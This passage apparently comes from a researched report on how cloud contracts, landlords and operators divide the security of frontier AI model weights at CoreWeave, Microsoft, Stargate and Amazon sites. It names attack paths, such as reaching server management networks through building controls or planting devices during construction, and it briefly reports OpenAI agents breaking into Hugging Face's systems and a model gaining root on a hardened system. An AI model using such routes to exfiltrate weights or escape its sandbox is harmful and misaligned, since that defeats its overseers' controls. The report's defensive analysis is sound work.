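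A lab that wanted protection against state attackers would probably have to pay extra for it. Under its agreement with OpenAI, CoreWeave must at least match recognized industry standards, such as SOC 2 and ISO. Anything stricter that OpenAI requests counts as a new feature, for which CoreWeave charges its costs plus a margin. CoreWeave can decline a request that is technologically or commercially impracticable, but the two companies must then meet within 10 days to look for an alternative. Shielded racks and escorts for every technician would presumably go through this process, unless the agreed standards already include them.

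OpenAI can ask for information about CoreWeave's security standards, but the main text gives it no right to audit CoreWeave. The security exhibit might. The filing gives only its title, "Security Standards", so neither the standards nor any audit terms in it are public. CoreWeave also redacted the following:

- how quickly it must tell OpenAI about a security incident, although OpenAI's own deadline of 72 hours is public;
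- the limits on what either company would have to pay after a breach;
- the names of the subcontractors that OpenAI has approved.

If someone stole the weights, the payment limits could greatly affect how much CoreWeave owed. Its liability is capped for breaching the security standards but not for breaching confidentiality. OpenAI might argue that a theft made possible by poor security breached both. Meta could not make that argument, because it agreed that a breach of the security section does not count as a breach of confidentiality. The published text of OpenAI's agreement has no such rule.

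Anthropic has its own multibillion-dollar, multiyear contract with CoreWeave, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026). The companies declined to disclose the precise financial terms. Anthropic may have asked for clauses like OpenAI's, but it could have bought a different service or negotiated different terms.

### What the landlord keeps

CoreWeave does not always control the building. It rents six data halls of 25 megawatts each from Applied Digital, a data center developer, under a lease included in Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025). The landlord provides the guards, key cards and video surveillance, and maintains the power and cooling equipment. It also has sole control of the shared areas outside the building. CoreWeave has to order connections to telecom networks through the landlord, and technicians make them in designated rooms.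 CoreWeave can take over the contract with the electric utility if the utility agrees, but that would not give it control of the landlord's electrical equipment.

The landlord's guards and entry systems must meet requirements in a schedule to the lease, which Applied Digital left out of the filing. If a lab wanted stricter rules for the guards, CoreWeave would have to get them into that schedule or a separate agreement. *Data Center Lease Considerations*, a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, recommends that leases restrict access by landlords and their agents, and links the issue to the clauses on maintenance, construction and confidentiality.

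Under its agreement with OpenAI, CoreWeave needs OpenAI's approval to subcontract any important part of the service, except to its own affiliates, and is liable for what its subcontractors do. An intrusion into a subcontractor's facility counts as a security incident if the facility is associated with OpenAI's confidential information. It is unclear whether a landlord counts as a subcontractor, partly because the list of approved companies is redacted.

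Contracts can also make an operator responsible to a company further along the chain. TeraWulf's *Form 10-K* includes a form of agreement for data center space that TeraWulf owns and leases to the cloud company Fluidstack. Fluidstack accepts responsibility to Google in that agreement for protecting Google's property in the space, including for any loss or damage Fluidstack's staff cause. Such a clause suits servers better than model weights, because a thief can copy weights without removing or damaging the original.

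## How do Microsoft and OpenAI divide the security of OpenAI's supercomputers?

OpenAI decides which of its employees and programs may access the model weights on the clusters that Microsoft runs for it. Microsoft controls the buildings, the machines, and the Azure cloud services that enforce many of OpenAI's decisions. Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, competes with it, and holds a license to its models, so it may lawfully use some of the weights it guards.

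### From an exclusive machine to shared sites

When Microsoft announced its first supercomputer for OpenAI in May 2020, it said it had built the machine, with 10,000 GPUs, exclusively for OpenAI. Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI at the same time, and had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams, according to Exame's *Nadella chama conselho que demitiu Altman de 'cidade de amadores' em julgamento* (2026), which covers Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

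Microsoft shares its later Fairwater sites more widely, and said that both OpenAI and its own AI teams would use them. It announced the first, in Wisconsin, in September 2025 and a second, in Atlanta, two months later. It has linked the two sites so that they can work on the same training run.

It is unclear how Microsoft separates OpenAI from its own researchers. OpenAI might have its own buildings, its own servers in a shared building, or only reserved time on servers that Microsoft's researchers use at other times. Reserved time would not amount to a dedicated cluster, and even separate servers could share a management network with Microsoft's. In either case, OpenAI would share facilities with people who build competing models.

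The arrangement with Microsoft covers only part of OpenAI's computing, because OpenAI also uses other clouds. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, but Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power (Microsoft, 2025). HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* lists deals with AWS, Oracle, Google Cloud and CoreWeave.

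### How OpenAI controls access to the weights

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) is the fullest public description of OpenAI's side. It predates Fairwater and most of the other cloud deals, and OpenAI warned that the design would change. OpenAI considered unreleased model weights the most important thing to protect. It ran its research clusters on Azure and used Kubernetes to assign work to the machines.

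In 2024, a researcher at OpenAI had to log in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, before opening unreleased model weights. Entra ID assesses the risk when a session begins and looks for unusual logins. OpenAI also used its own detection tools, and researchers reached the clusters through a VPN, an encrypted connection to a private network.

She would then need permission for that particular storage. OpenAI built a service called AccessManager that sends each request to the approvers named in OpenAI's policy. Access to weights requires more than one approval. The permission expires after a set time unless someone renews it. People who cannot find the right role tend to request one that grants far too much access, so OpenAI also connected GPT-4 to AccessManager to suggest narrow roles, though humans still made the decision.

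Once she had permission, she could request the file, and Azure would check her identity and authorization again before the storage system released it. The storage had a private link to OpenAI's environment, which reduced its exposure to the internet. If she tried to send a copy to an outside address, the network would block it unless OpenAI had put that address on a short list of permitted destinations.

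This list restricts where data can go, while the egress limit in the SL5 Standard restricts how much can leave. An attacker who took over a permitted destination might be able to send an entire model there, unless another control stopped the transfer. OpenAI said it had other ways to detect theft but withheld the details.

Each job also received only the permissions it needed, and a key management service gave passwords and other secrets only to authorized users and jobs. For some riskier tasks, OpenAI added gVisor, software that puts an extra barrier between a program and the host's operating system. More than one person had to approve changes to the code that configured the clusters, which prevented a single engineer from rewriting the access controls and avoiding the approvers.

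These claims come from OpenAI itself. It introduced its list of protections for weights with the words "These measures may include", and said that research sometimes required exceptions, with other controls to compensate. An outside security consultancy had tried to break into the research environment, but OpenAI did not name the firm or give its findings.

### Where the design relies on Azure

OpenAI uses AccessManager to decide who should have access, but Azure enforces the decision. Entra ID verifies the researcher's identity, and Azure's storage service releases the file. Someone who controlled either service could therefore get the weights without OpenAI's approval. This is an inference from the published design, but the danger is realistic because attackers have forged Microsoft login credentials before.

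Encryption could protect the weights from such an attacker if OpenAI kept the key. In the 2024 post, OpenAI did not mention encrypting the weights or say whether Microsoft ran the key management service. It also did not say whether the servers ran Microsoft's hypervisor, which could give Microsoft's administrators another route to the weights.

OpenAI had already acknowledged that it needed help from its suppliers. In May 2024, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* called for six security measures to complement existing ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*, they included trusted computing for accelerators, stronger isolation of networks and tenants, and better data center security. A customer can't add most of these to a rented cluster alone. Chip makers have to build the accelerators differently, and Microsoft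 has to change its buildings and networks.

A more recent OpenAI job advertisement, for an *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, describes identity systems that protect weights "across multiple cloud environments". OpenAI has presumably had to reduce its dependence on Azure's access controls, or at least make them work alongside those of other clouds. It is unclear whether OpenAI's identity systems are still based on Entra ID.

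### What Microsoft protects

Microsoft describes its security measures for Azure as a whole. They probably apply to OpenAI's clusters too, but that is an inference, and OpenAI may have negotiated stricter ones.

In Azure's general documentation, Microsoft says it admits people to its data centers only for an approved reason and a limited time. Guards and biometric checks control the doors, and anyone entering or leaving the server floor must pass through a metal detector. The exit screening helps stop technicians from stealing drives. Microsoft also wipes or destroys old drives itself, or has this done under its own procedures.

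Microsoft maintains the hosts and, on virtualized servers, the hypervisor. It says its engineers have no access to customer data by default and must request temporary permission when a repair requires it. For some services, customers can buy Customer Lockbox, which lets them approve or reject these requests. Customer Lockbox resembles AccessManager, except that Microsoft built Lockbox to restrict its own engineers.

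Two security chips protect the servers at a lower level. The first, Cerberus, sits between a processor and the memory that stores its firmware. It checks the firmware before the processor runs it and can block unauthorized versions. This would help against the firmware attack described in the previous section. Microsoft has published the Cerberus design, so outsiders can examine it.

Microsoft announced the other chip, the Azure Integrated HSM, in November 2024 and said it would install one in every new server from 2025. The chip stores encryption keys and uses them internally, so software on the server cannot read them. An intruder could not copy a key and use it to decrypt stolen checkpoints elsewhere. But an intruder who controlled the server might still be able to use the chip to decrypt a checkpoint, and the weights would then be readable in memory.

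Both chips protect OpenAI better from a dishonest technician than from Microsoft itself, because Microsoft designed them and decides which firmware its servers should accept. To protect itself from Microsoft, OpenAI would need proof that does not require trusting Microsoft, such as remote attestation signed by an independent chip maker.

### The new requirements for Astra

OpenAI tightened its part of the security in the summer of 2026, mainly because of what its own models could do. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned that another model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI promised stricter controls, including better protection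 and encryption for model weights, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out requirements for its research clusters:

- Programs that run code written by a model, or other untrusted code, need stronger isolation.
- Riskier jobs must be cut off from the internet in such a way that a single break-in cannot restore the connection or open another internal network.
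- Fewer people and programs may keep permanent privileges, and OpenAI removes shared services that might be vulnerable.
- OpenAI's own models will continuously test these barriers with simulated attacks.

The strictest version applies to Astra and to all cybersecurity work. On August 18, a significant number of jobs still had to be moved to compliant environments. OpenAI restarted the large training run it had paused on August 28, after the new requirements were in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, its *Safety overview* (2026) listed checkpoint encryption among the steps the company had taken to secure internal development.

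Encrypting checkpoints closes one gap in the 2024 description, at least in principle. How well it protects them from Microsoft's staff depends on who holds the keys and where the checkpoints are decrypted, and OpenAI has disclosed neither.

The new rules also make Microsoft's layer more important, because an attack could now start from a model inside the cluster. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to gain root access from an ordinary user account. A model that did this on a training server could reach weights that OpenAI's rules did not allow it to access. It might also attack the hypervisor or firmware, which Microsoft would have to defend. OpenAI's four announcements do not mention Microsoft, so it is unclear which company has to make the changes below the operating system.

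### Does Microsoft have a right to the weights?

Microsoft does more than rent servers to OpenAI; it also has an interest in the company's technology. In 2019 it invested $1 billion in exchange for a share of profits and an exclusive license to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, Exame reports. In 2023 Nadella boasted, "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data", a line quoted from the trial in Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026). But *Nadella’s Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft’s Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit* (Waters, 2026) reports that he testified that Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but no operational control of the company.

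For years those rights depended on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the companies' 2019 contract defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explains that only OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had arrived, and that Microsoft would then risk losing access to later models.

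The October 2025 agreement removed much of that risk. Microsoft received rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI, subject to unspecified "safety guardrails". An independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to "research IP", meaning OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models, would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first.

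The announcement counts models intended only for research or internal use as research IP. Beyond that, it excludes model weights, architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models from research IP, and states that Microsoft retains its rights to them. Glenn Lockwood, in his notes on the agreement, finds the distinction between research and other IP unclear. The most natural reading is that Microsoft's rights to weights last longer for models meant for customers than for models OpenAI keeps for itself.

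The companies revised the agreement on April 27, 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's "IP for models and products" through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention research IP, weights or the AGI panel. As recently as February, the companies said that the process for determining AGI was unchanged, according to a timeline by Willison (2026). Because the April deal amends the earlier agreement, some of its terms may still apply.

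| Weights | Terms of October 2025 | Terms since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that OpenAI sells | Exclusive license through 2032 | Non-exclusive license through 2032 |
| Unreleased models meant for customers | Apparently the same license; date of handover not public | Apparently the same license; date of handover not public |
| Models only for research or internal use | Apparently research rights, ending in 2030 or at verified AGI | Not stated |

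There is good evidence that Microsoft receives working copies of OpenAI's weights, although a license to use them does not necessarily entitle it to open every storage system that contains them. In a February 2026 statement, the two companies said that Microsoft had a "license and access" to the intellectual property in OpenAI's models. *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft began selling GPT-6 Astra through Foundry, its own service for running AI models, within days of the model's release. Microsoft could hardly do this without the weights on machines it runs. OpenAI said in 2023 that Microsoft was the only outside company to receive its unreleased models, which suggests that copies can arrive before release, although that practice may have changed.

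### What would count as theft

A Microsoft engineer who copies Astra's weights to a personal drive is stealing them, whatever the license allows, but Microsoft is probably using its license if it copies them to another of its own data centers to serve customers. OpenAI could not distinguish these cases from a log showing only that someone at Microsoft had read the file, because it would also need to know the copy's purpose and destination.

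Use by Microsoft's own AI researchers is harder to judge. The earlier contract barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own. The 2025 agreement lets Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with others. If it uses OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declares AGI, the resulting models are subject to compute thresholds, which the companies describe as significantly larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time. The agreement could therefore permit Microsoft to copy weights into a competing project, at least in some circumstances, but that depends on the full terms, and the public summaries are not detailed enough to settle it.

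OpenAI says in a security document for its OpenAI for Countries program that nobody gets access to its models without OpenAI's direct approval. This is compatible with Microsoft's license if OpenAI counts the license as advance approval, but then the statement would not mean that OpenAI approves each use.

Microsoft has reasons both to protect the weights and to look at them. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion in October 2025 and could lose value if a rival stole the models. But Microsoft has listed OpenAI as a competitor since 2024, according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*. Microsoft has little reason to steal a model it can already use. It would be more tempted by anything outside the license, which might include OpenAI's newest research methods and internal-only models.

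Keeping Microsoft's staff out of the training cluster is still worthwhile for OpenAI because it protects unfinished models and research, and reduces the number of people who could sell the weights. Once Microsoft receives a finished model, however, an outside attacker can target Microsoft's copy instead. Even if OpenAI encrypted every checkpoint and required several approvals for every download, a thief might still find the same weights on a Foundry server, where Microsoft's rules apply.

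## Who builds, owns and runs OpenAI's Stargate sites?

At the Stargate sites, several companies divide the work that Microsoft does alone in its own data centers. Oracle provides the cloud service at the main American sites, but other companies own the land, construct the buildings and supply much of the power. Stargate is a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, and Oracle (2025) describes it as a $500 billion effort to build AI infrastructure across the United States. Its flagship site is a campus in Abilene, Texas.

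### The companies behind Abilene

Developers first planned the site as a cryptocurrency mine and enlarged it after ChatGPT set off the AI boom, as O'Brien reports in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (2026). Lancium, which develops land and power connections for data centers, owns the land and electrical infrastructure, according to Baxtel's trade directory entry *Lancium*. Crusoe leases the land from Lancium and builds the data centers. In an announcement by the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025), Lancium's chief executive called his company the "master developer" and Crusoe its "specialty developer", with "more to follow".

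Crusoe (2024) announced the project that July and said it would own the data center. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that by October Crusoe had two partners to provide the capital, the investment firm Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, which finances data center operators, while Crusoe would build and operate the campus. In May 2025, Crusoe (2025) described a $15 billion joint venture among the three companies to fund eight buildings. The research firm Sacra puts the financing at $9.6 billion of debt from JPMorgan and $5 billion of equity from Crusoe and Blue Owl, and the lease at 15 years.

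Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025) describes the tenant only as a Fortune 100 hyperscaler that has leased the entire campus of 32 data halls. Asplund, in *Unmentioned Stargate partner*, identifies the tenant as Oracle and notes that OpenAI did not mention Crusoe when it announced Stargate. Oracle began delivering racks of Nvidia chips in June 2025, and that September Crusoe (2025) said the first phase was running on Oracle's cloud service. OpenAI uses that service to train and run its models.

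Three main agreements therefore connect the land to OpenAI:

1. Lancium leases the land to Crusoe.
2. The joint venture leases the buildings to Oracle.
3. Oracle provides computing to OpenAI.

The Abilene campus is behind schedule. In September 2025, Oracle expected all eight buildings to be finished by mid-2026. By March 2026, Crusoe had completed two and planned to finish the other six by the end of the year. In October, TechRadar's *Massive 1.5 million sq ft data center campus planned for West Texas* described OpenAI as using the facility, but did not state how many buildings were finished.

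OpenAI dropped a planned expansion in Abilene in March 2026, and Microsoft took over the project. Crusoe is building two data centers and a power plant for Microsoft next to OpenAI's campus (Crusoe, 2026). In July, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks data centers, listed the site as under construction and owned by Microsoft. TechRadar expects Microsoft to lease the extra capacity, so it is unclear whether Microsoft will own or lease the site.

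### Who can probably reach what

The companies do not explain in their announcements who may enter which rooms or log in to which systems. In the table below, italics mark inferences from each company's role. The contracts may be stricter.

| Company | Role | Physical access | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancium | Owns the land and electrical infrastructure | *Grounds and substation* | *Some power controls* |
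| AEP Texas | Electric utility | *Grid connection* | *Its own meters and grid equipment* |
| Blue Owl and Primary Digital | Finance the buildings with Crusoe | *Occasional inspections* | *None* |
| Crusoe | Builds and operates the campus | *Every building before handover; afterwards mainly power and cooling rooms* | *Building controls, but not the servers* |
| Oracle | Leases the buildings and runs the cloud service | *Data halls* | *Servers and their management network, unless OpenAI has negotiated limits* |
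| OpenAI | Uses the computing | *Whatever Oracle allows* | *Its own software and data* |

SiliconANGLE describes Crusoe as the campus operator, which is compatible with Oracle's role if Crusoe runs the buildings and Oracle runs the machines. Their responsibilities would then meet, and perhaps overlap, somewhere near the racks. Crusoe designed the buildings for direct-to-chip liquid cooling, in which pipes carry coolant to the processors inside the servers. If a connection leaks, the repair could involve both Crusoe's cooling equipment and Oracle's server, and a technician from either company might have to open the rack.

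The power plant involves another legal entity. Meszaros (2025), in *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center*, notified Texas regulators that responsibility for the site's air-pollution permit had passed from the previous applicant, Abilene DC 1, to the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association in June 2025. Longhorn is the campus's name in state records. Both of the association's contacts have Crusoe email addresses, and one is Crusoe's senior director for environment, health and safety.

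A draft of the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Federal Operating Permit* gives the association authority to operate the site and the equipment that produces emissions. This is a pollution permit, so it does not establish who may enter a data hall. The association's name suggests that it manages shared property for several owners, but the filing lists no members. Crusoe's employees probably run the plant for the association. If OpenAI wanted to set security rules for the plant, it would first have to find out whether Crusoe, the joint venture or the association could agree to them.

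### Different landlords in Shackelford County and New Mexico

Oracle works with other developers elsewhere. In Shackelford County, near Abilene, its partners are Vantage Data Centers and VoltaGrid, a power company. They plan ten buildings on 700 acres. In September 2025, Oracle expected the first building in the second half of 2026.

VoltaGrid has applied for its own permit to run gas engines for a data center campus in the county, according to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality. This is almost certainly the same campus. The engines would be at a separate facility nearby, so VoltaGrid's staff may have no reason to enter the data halls. In Abilene, by contrast, Crusoe is involved in both the data halls and the power plant.

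In Doña Ana County, New Mexico, Oracle's partners are STACK Infrastructure and Orion Digital Infrastructure. They plan four buildings on 1,400 acres, with gas turbines that would power the campus independently of the local grid. As of September 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* listed the site as under construction, with Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user.

Oracle and OpenAI are involved in all three of these campuses, but each has a different developer. A security rule that Oracle negotiates with Crusoe does not bind Vantage or STACK, so Oracle has to repeat the negotiation at each site. An attacker could target whichever developer has the weakest security. OpenAI can reduce this risk by demanding the same terms everywhere, and Oracle may already do so. Oracle's fact sheet for the three campuses covers jobs, water and energy, but lists no security requirements.

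### Builders beside live halls

OpenAI began using Abilene long before Crusoe finished building it. In September 2025, one building was running OpenAI's work while crews built seven more. Oracle counted more than 6,400 construction workers on the site every day, nearly four times the roughly 1,700 permanent jobs it expected at the campus and its planned expansion.

Most of these workers had no reason to enter the live building, and a fence with its own guards could keep them out. But a large workforce that changes from week to week makes it harder to notice someone who does not belong. Crews can also cut a buried power or fiber line by accident, or do it on purpose and make it look like an accident.

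The unfinished buildings may be the greater danger. Electricians, pipefitters and network installers need to work inside the walls and under the floors of rooms that will later hold servers. Someone could hide a listening device or tap a cable duct months before Oracle installs the first rack. Guarding the hall once it is live would not prevent this. Oracle would have to control who works on sensitive areas during construction, or search each building thoroughly before moving in. RAND requires sweeps for hidden devices from SL3 upwards, but they are difficult in a building with several data halls and a short deadline. Crusoe started construction of the first two buildings in June 2024, and OpenAI began running workloads there less than a year later.

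Even after Crusoe finishes OpenAI's eight buildings, its crews may still be working next door on a project for Microsoft, one of OpenAI's competitors. The two campuses may have separate gates and roads, but Crusoe has not described any in its announcements.

### Controls for power and cooling

A large data center has building controls, a network of computers that run its pumps, valves, fans and electrical switches. The company that operates the building needs access to these controls, and equipment suppliers often want remote access for maintenance. The risks below are inferences from how such systems generally work, not reports of an attack on a Stargate site.

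Suppose an intruder steals a Crusoe technician's password and stops the cooling pumps for one hall. The processors heat up, and the servers slow down or shut off to prevent damage. Training stops, and OpenAI later has to resume from the last checkpoint. The intruder has wasted expensive computing time but has not accessed the weights.

Stealing them would require a connection between the building controls and the servers. One could exist, because Crusoe needs to know how much heat the racks produce and Oracle needs to know whether the coolant is flowing. If the companies exchange these readings through a device connected to both networks, an intruder could try to use it to reach Oracle's management network, where the BMCs are. A data diode would block traffic between the networks in one direction. The building controls may also run the door locks, in which case an intruder could open a hall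 for an accomplice.

Power has similar weaknesses, and the design differs between sites. Oracle says Abilene mainly uses the regional grid and that the gas plant will ultimately serve as backup. O'Brien puts the plant's capacity at 350 megawatts, less than a third of the 1.2 gigawatts planned for the eight buildings, so the plant could not keep a full campus running if the grid connection failed. More generators could help, and the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* says Crusoe has applied to install them for the data center buildings.

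The plant may already be more than a backup. "We're burning gas to run this data center," OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said when he visited in 2025. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* includes a thermal image from late March of one of the ten turbines running. Operators also have to test backup turbines, so a single image can't show how often the turbines run.

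The New Mexico campus would rely entirely on its own power plant. This would protect it from failures of the local grid and attacks on it, but would give whoever controls the plant more leverage over the site. Oracle says the plant will have "advanced controls and real-time monitoring". Operators need these to balance supply and demand, but an intruder could misuse them.

Even without breaking in, a power company's engineers might also be able to tell when a major training run starts or fails, because large runs use a great deal of electricity. That information could interest a rival lab, though it would be worth far less than the model weights.

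### Getting a new rule to the technician

Each extra company makes it harder for OpenAI to change the rules. Suppose OpenAI decides that everyone who services the cooling equipment in a live hall must pass a stricter background check. It has to ask Oracle, which sells it the computing. Oracle then has to ask its landlord, the joint venture. The joint venture has to get Crusoe to apply the rule to Crusoe's own staff and add it to Crusoe's contracts with cooling suppliers. A supplier that uses local repair firms would have to pass the rule on to them.

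Any company along the way can refuse, ask for more money or interpret the rule loosely. The lease could make changes easier if it lets Oracle update the security requirements, but if it fixes them for 15 years, Oracle would have to renegotiate. This could matter soon because OpenAI announced its stricter controls for Astra in August 2026, more than two years after Crusoe started construction, and the lease is unlikely to have anticipated them in detail.

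Lancium, like Hut 8 in the deal reported for Anthropic, may have no contract with the lab or the operator. OpenAI could ask all the companies to sign one security agreement, and it should have the bargaining power to get one because it uses the entire campus. It may have done so privately.

### Do narrow roles limit the damage?

Dividing the work among separate companies arguably makes the site safer, since it might have the same effect as intelligence agencies splitting up secrets so that no one person knows everything. TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* reports that Lancium only finds the land and provides the power infrastructure. Blue Owl says that under its usual type of lease, it takes on no risk from construction, power, fiber connections or operations. That statement is about financial risk and isn't specific to Abilene, where Blue Owl helps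 to sponsor the construction. But a company with no operating duties has little reason to send people into the data halls.

The argument works well for the investors, since Blue Owl, Primary Digital and JPMorgan can finance a building without having logins or key cards. It also works fairly well for model weights in general, since only Oracle and OpenAI clearly need access to the servers, and a bribed employee at the utility could not copy a checkpoint.

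It is much weaker for Crusoe, whose role is broad. Crusoe co-owns and constructs the buildings, operates the campus and supplies the contacts for the power plant. It also works for OpenAI's competitors. Besides Microsoft's project next door, it is developing a campus for Google in Armstrong County, Texas, and Meta is reportedly a prospective tenant at another in Childress. An engineer who knows the layout of OpenAI's halls could be working on a rival's site the following year.

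Even Lancium may still have a role after the site starts running. In 2024, Crusoe listed "power orchestration" among Lancium's services, a term that usually means adjusting a site's electricity use or sources to suit the grid. If Lancium does this in Abilene, it has some continuing control over the power supply. Vaughan, Pau and Liu report in *Nvidia to Invest Up to $3 Billion in Blackstone-Backed Power Firm* that Nvidia has agreed to buy a stake in Lancium. A stake does not automatically give an investor access to the site, but Nvidia would then have an interest in both the chips and the company that supplies their power infrastructure.

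Dividing the work also doesn't keep the site secret, because each company needs its own permits, loans and publicity, which produce public records. The filing by Meszaros gives the campus's coordinates, directions to the entrance road and the names and phone numbers of its contacts. Oracle's fact sheet is labeled "Confidential – Oracle Internal" but is on a congressman's website. A campus this size is hard to hide anyway, since it is visible from space, but the published contacts give a spy a list of people to approach.

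Microsoft could get much of the same benefit within one company by giving its electricians no access to servers and its server administrators no access to the power plant. The protection comes from these limits on access, which OpenAI would have to verify in either case. Separate employers help if they enforce the limits independently, because a corrupt manager at Crusoe has no authority to order an Oracle administrator to open a storage system. But using separate employers also gives an attacker more companies to infiltrate.

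### A landlord with ties to a foreign government

Stargate UAE is the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The AI company G42 leads the campus project, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. The foreign partners in Stargate UAE are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. It is planned to have 1 gigawatt of capacity and cost $30 billion.

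Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the completed site will be able to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the world's most advanced AI models. If OpenAI runs its models there, it will need to keep copies of their weights on the site, where its landlord would answer to an official responsible for the host country's security. There is no public evidence that the UAE intends to take the weights, and as a partner it would risk losing its supply of American chips by doing so. But the host government could change the guards' orders or demand entry under its own laws, which Crusoe can't do in Texas.

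In return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. Cutting those ties reduces the risk that equipment or knowledge will pass through G42 to China. As reported, the conditions do not cover who may enter the data halls or who holds the encryption keys, though the chips' export licenses may add further rules.

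War has since made physical attack the more urgent concern. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two AWS data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and AWS was still reporting service disruptions in the region in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked.

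Work on the first phase has continued. In October, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reported that the first 200 megawatts were almost finished and quoted an executive of a state-owned AI company who said work had never stopped. The rest of the campus will probably change. Reuters' sources expected the UAE to replace the single large campus with a network of data centers around the country. Officials were also considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, and air defenses, including interceptors and jamming equipment. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details.

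Spreading the halls out would make it harder for one missile to stop everything, but it would also work against the SL5 Standard's aim of keeping each weight enclave in one facility. Every new location would need its own guards, repair staff and power equipment, and any site that ran the models would need another copy of the weights. Backup cooling would help against both a bomb and an attack on the building controls. Air defenses would probably bring soldiers or military contractors to the area, although they would not need to enter the halls.

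Officials are considering putting the facilities with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. It is unclear whether OpenAI's weights would go there. If they did, they would be safer from missiles, but OpenAI might have to share a site with the UAE's military.

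## Can Amazon's staff reach Anthropic's weights on Project Rainier?

Most Amazon staff probably can't reach the weights. Amazon says it built its cloud servers without any way for its staff to log in, so there is no administrator account to misuse or steal. Microsoft, by comparison, lets its engineers request temporary access when a repair requires it. But Amazon writes the software that keeps its staff out, and can replace it while customers' programs are running. Anthropic is therefore much better protected against one dishonest employee than against Amazon itself.

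### What Amazon built

Amazon does nearly all of the work on Project Rainier itself, whereas the Abilene campus relies on Nvidia to make the chips, Oracle to run the servers and Crusoe to operate the site. Amazon says it controls everything from the smallest components of the chip to the design of the data center. An attacker therefore has fewer companies to infiltrate, but no outside operator is there to notice if Amazon breaks its own rules.

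Amazon announced in October 2025 that the cluster was in use, with nearly half a million Trainium2 chips. It expected Anthropic to use more than a million of these chips by the end of that year, according to Reuters' *Amazon launches AI infrastructure project, to power Anthropic's Claude model* (2025). Anthropic was using more than a million by April 2026, but it is unclear how many of them are in Rainier. Under the April agreement, Anthropic will have nearly 1 gigawatt of Trainium2 and newer Trainium3 capacity by the end of 2026, and can eventually get up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon.

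Accounts of the cluster's location differ. Amazon names St. Joseph County, Indiana, as one of the sites. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) cites one unnamed person who also placed parts of the cluster in Pennsylvania and Mississippi. SiliconANGLE (2025) described a single campus whose seven buildings held all of the nearly 500,000 chips, and reported plans for 23 more buildings and over 2.2 gigawatts.

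Albergotti also reports that most of the chips run inference. If so, much of the cluster holds finished models, which Jain and colleagues consider more exposed than models in training.

Each server contains 16 Trainium2 chips. Amazon connects four servers into an UltraServer through NeuronLink, its fast link between chips. A second network, Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), connects UltraServers within and between data centers. Half a million chips would fill about 31,000 servers, so technicians almost certainly have some to repair every day.

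### How Nitro works

Amazon launched Nitro in 2017. AWS (2024) says that every server type added since the start of 2018 to EC2, Amazon's computer rental service, is built on Nitro.

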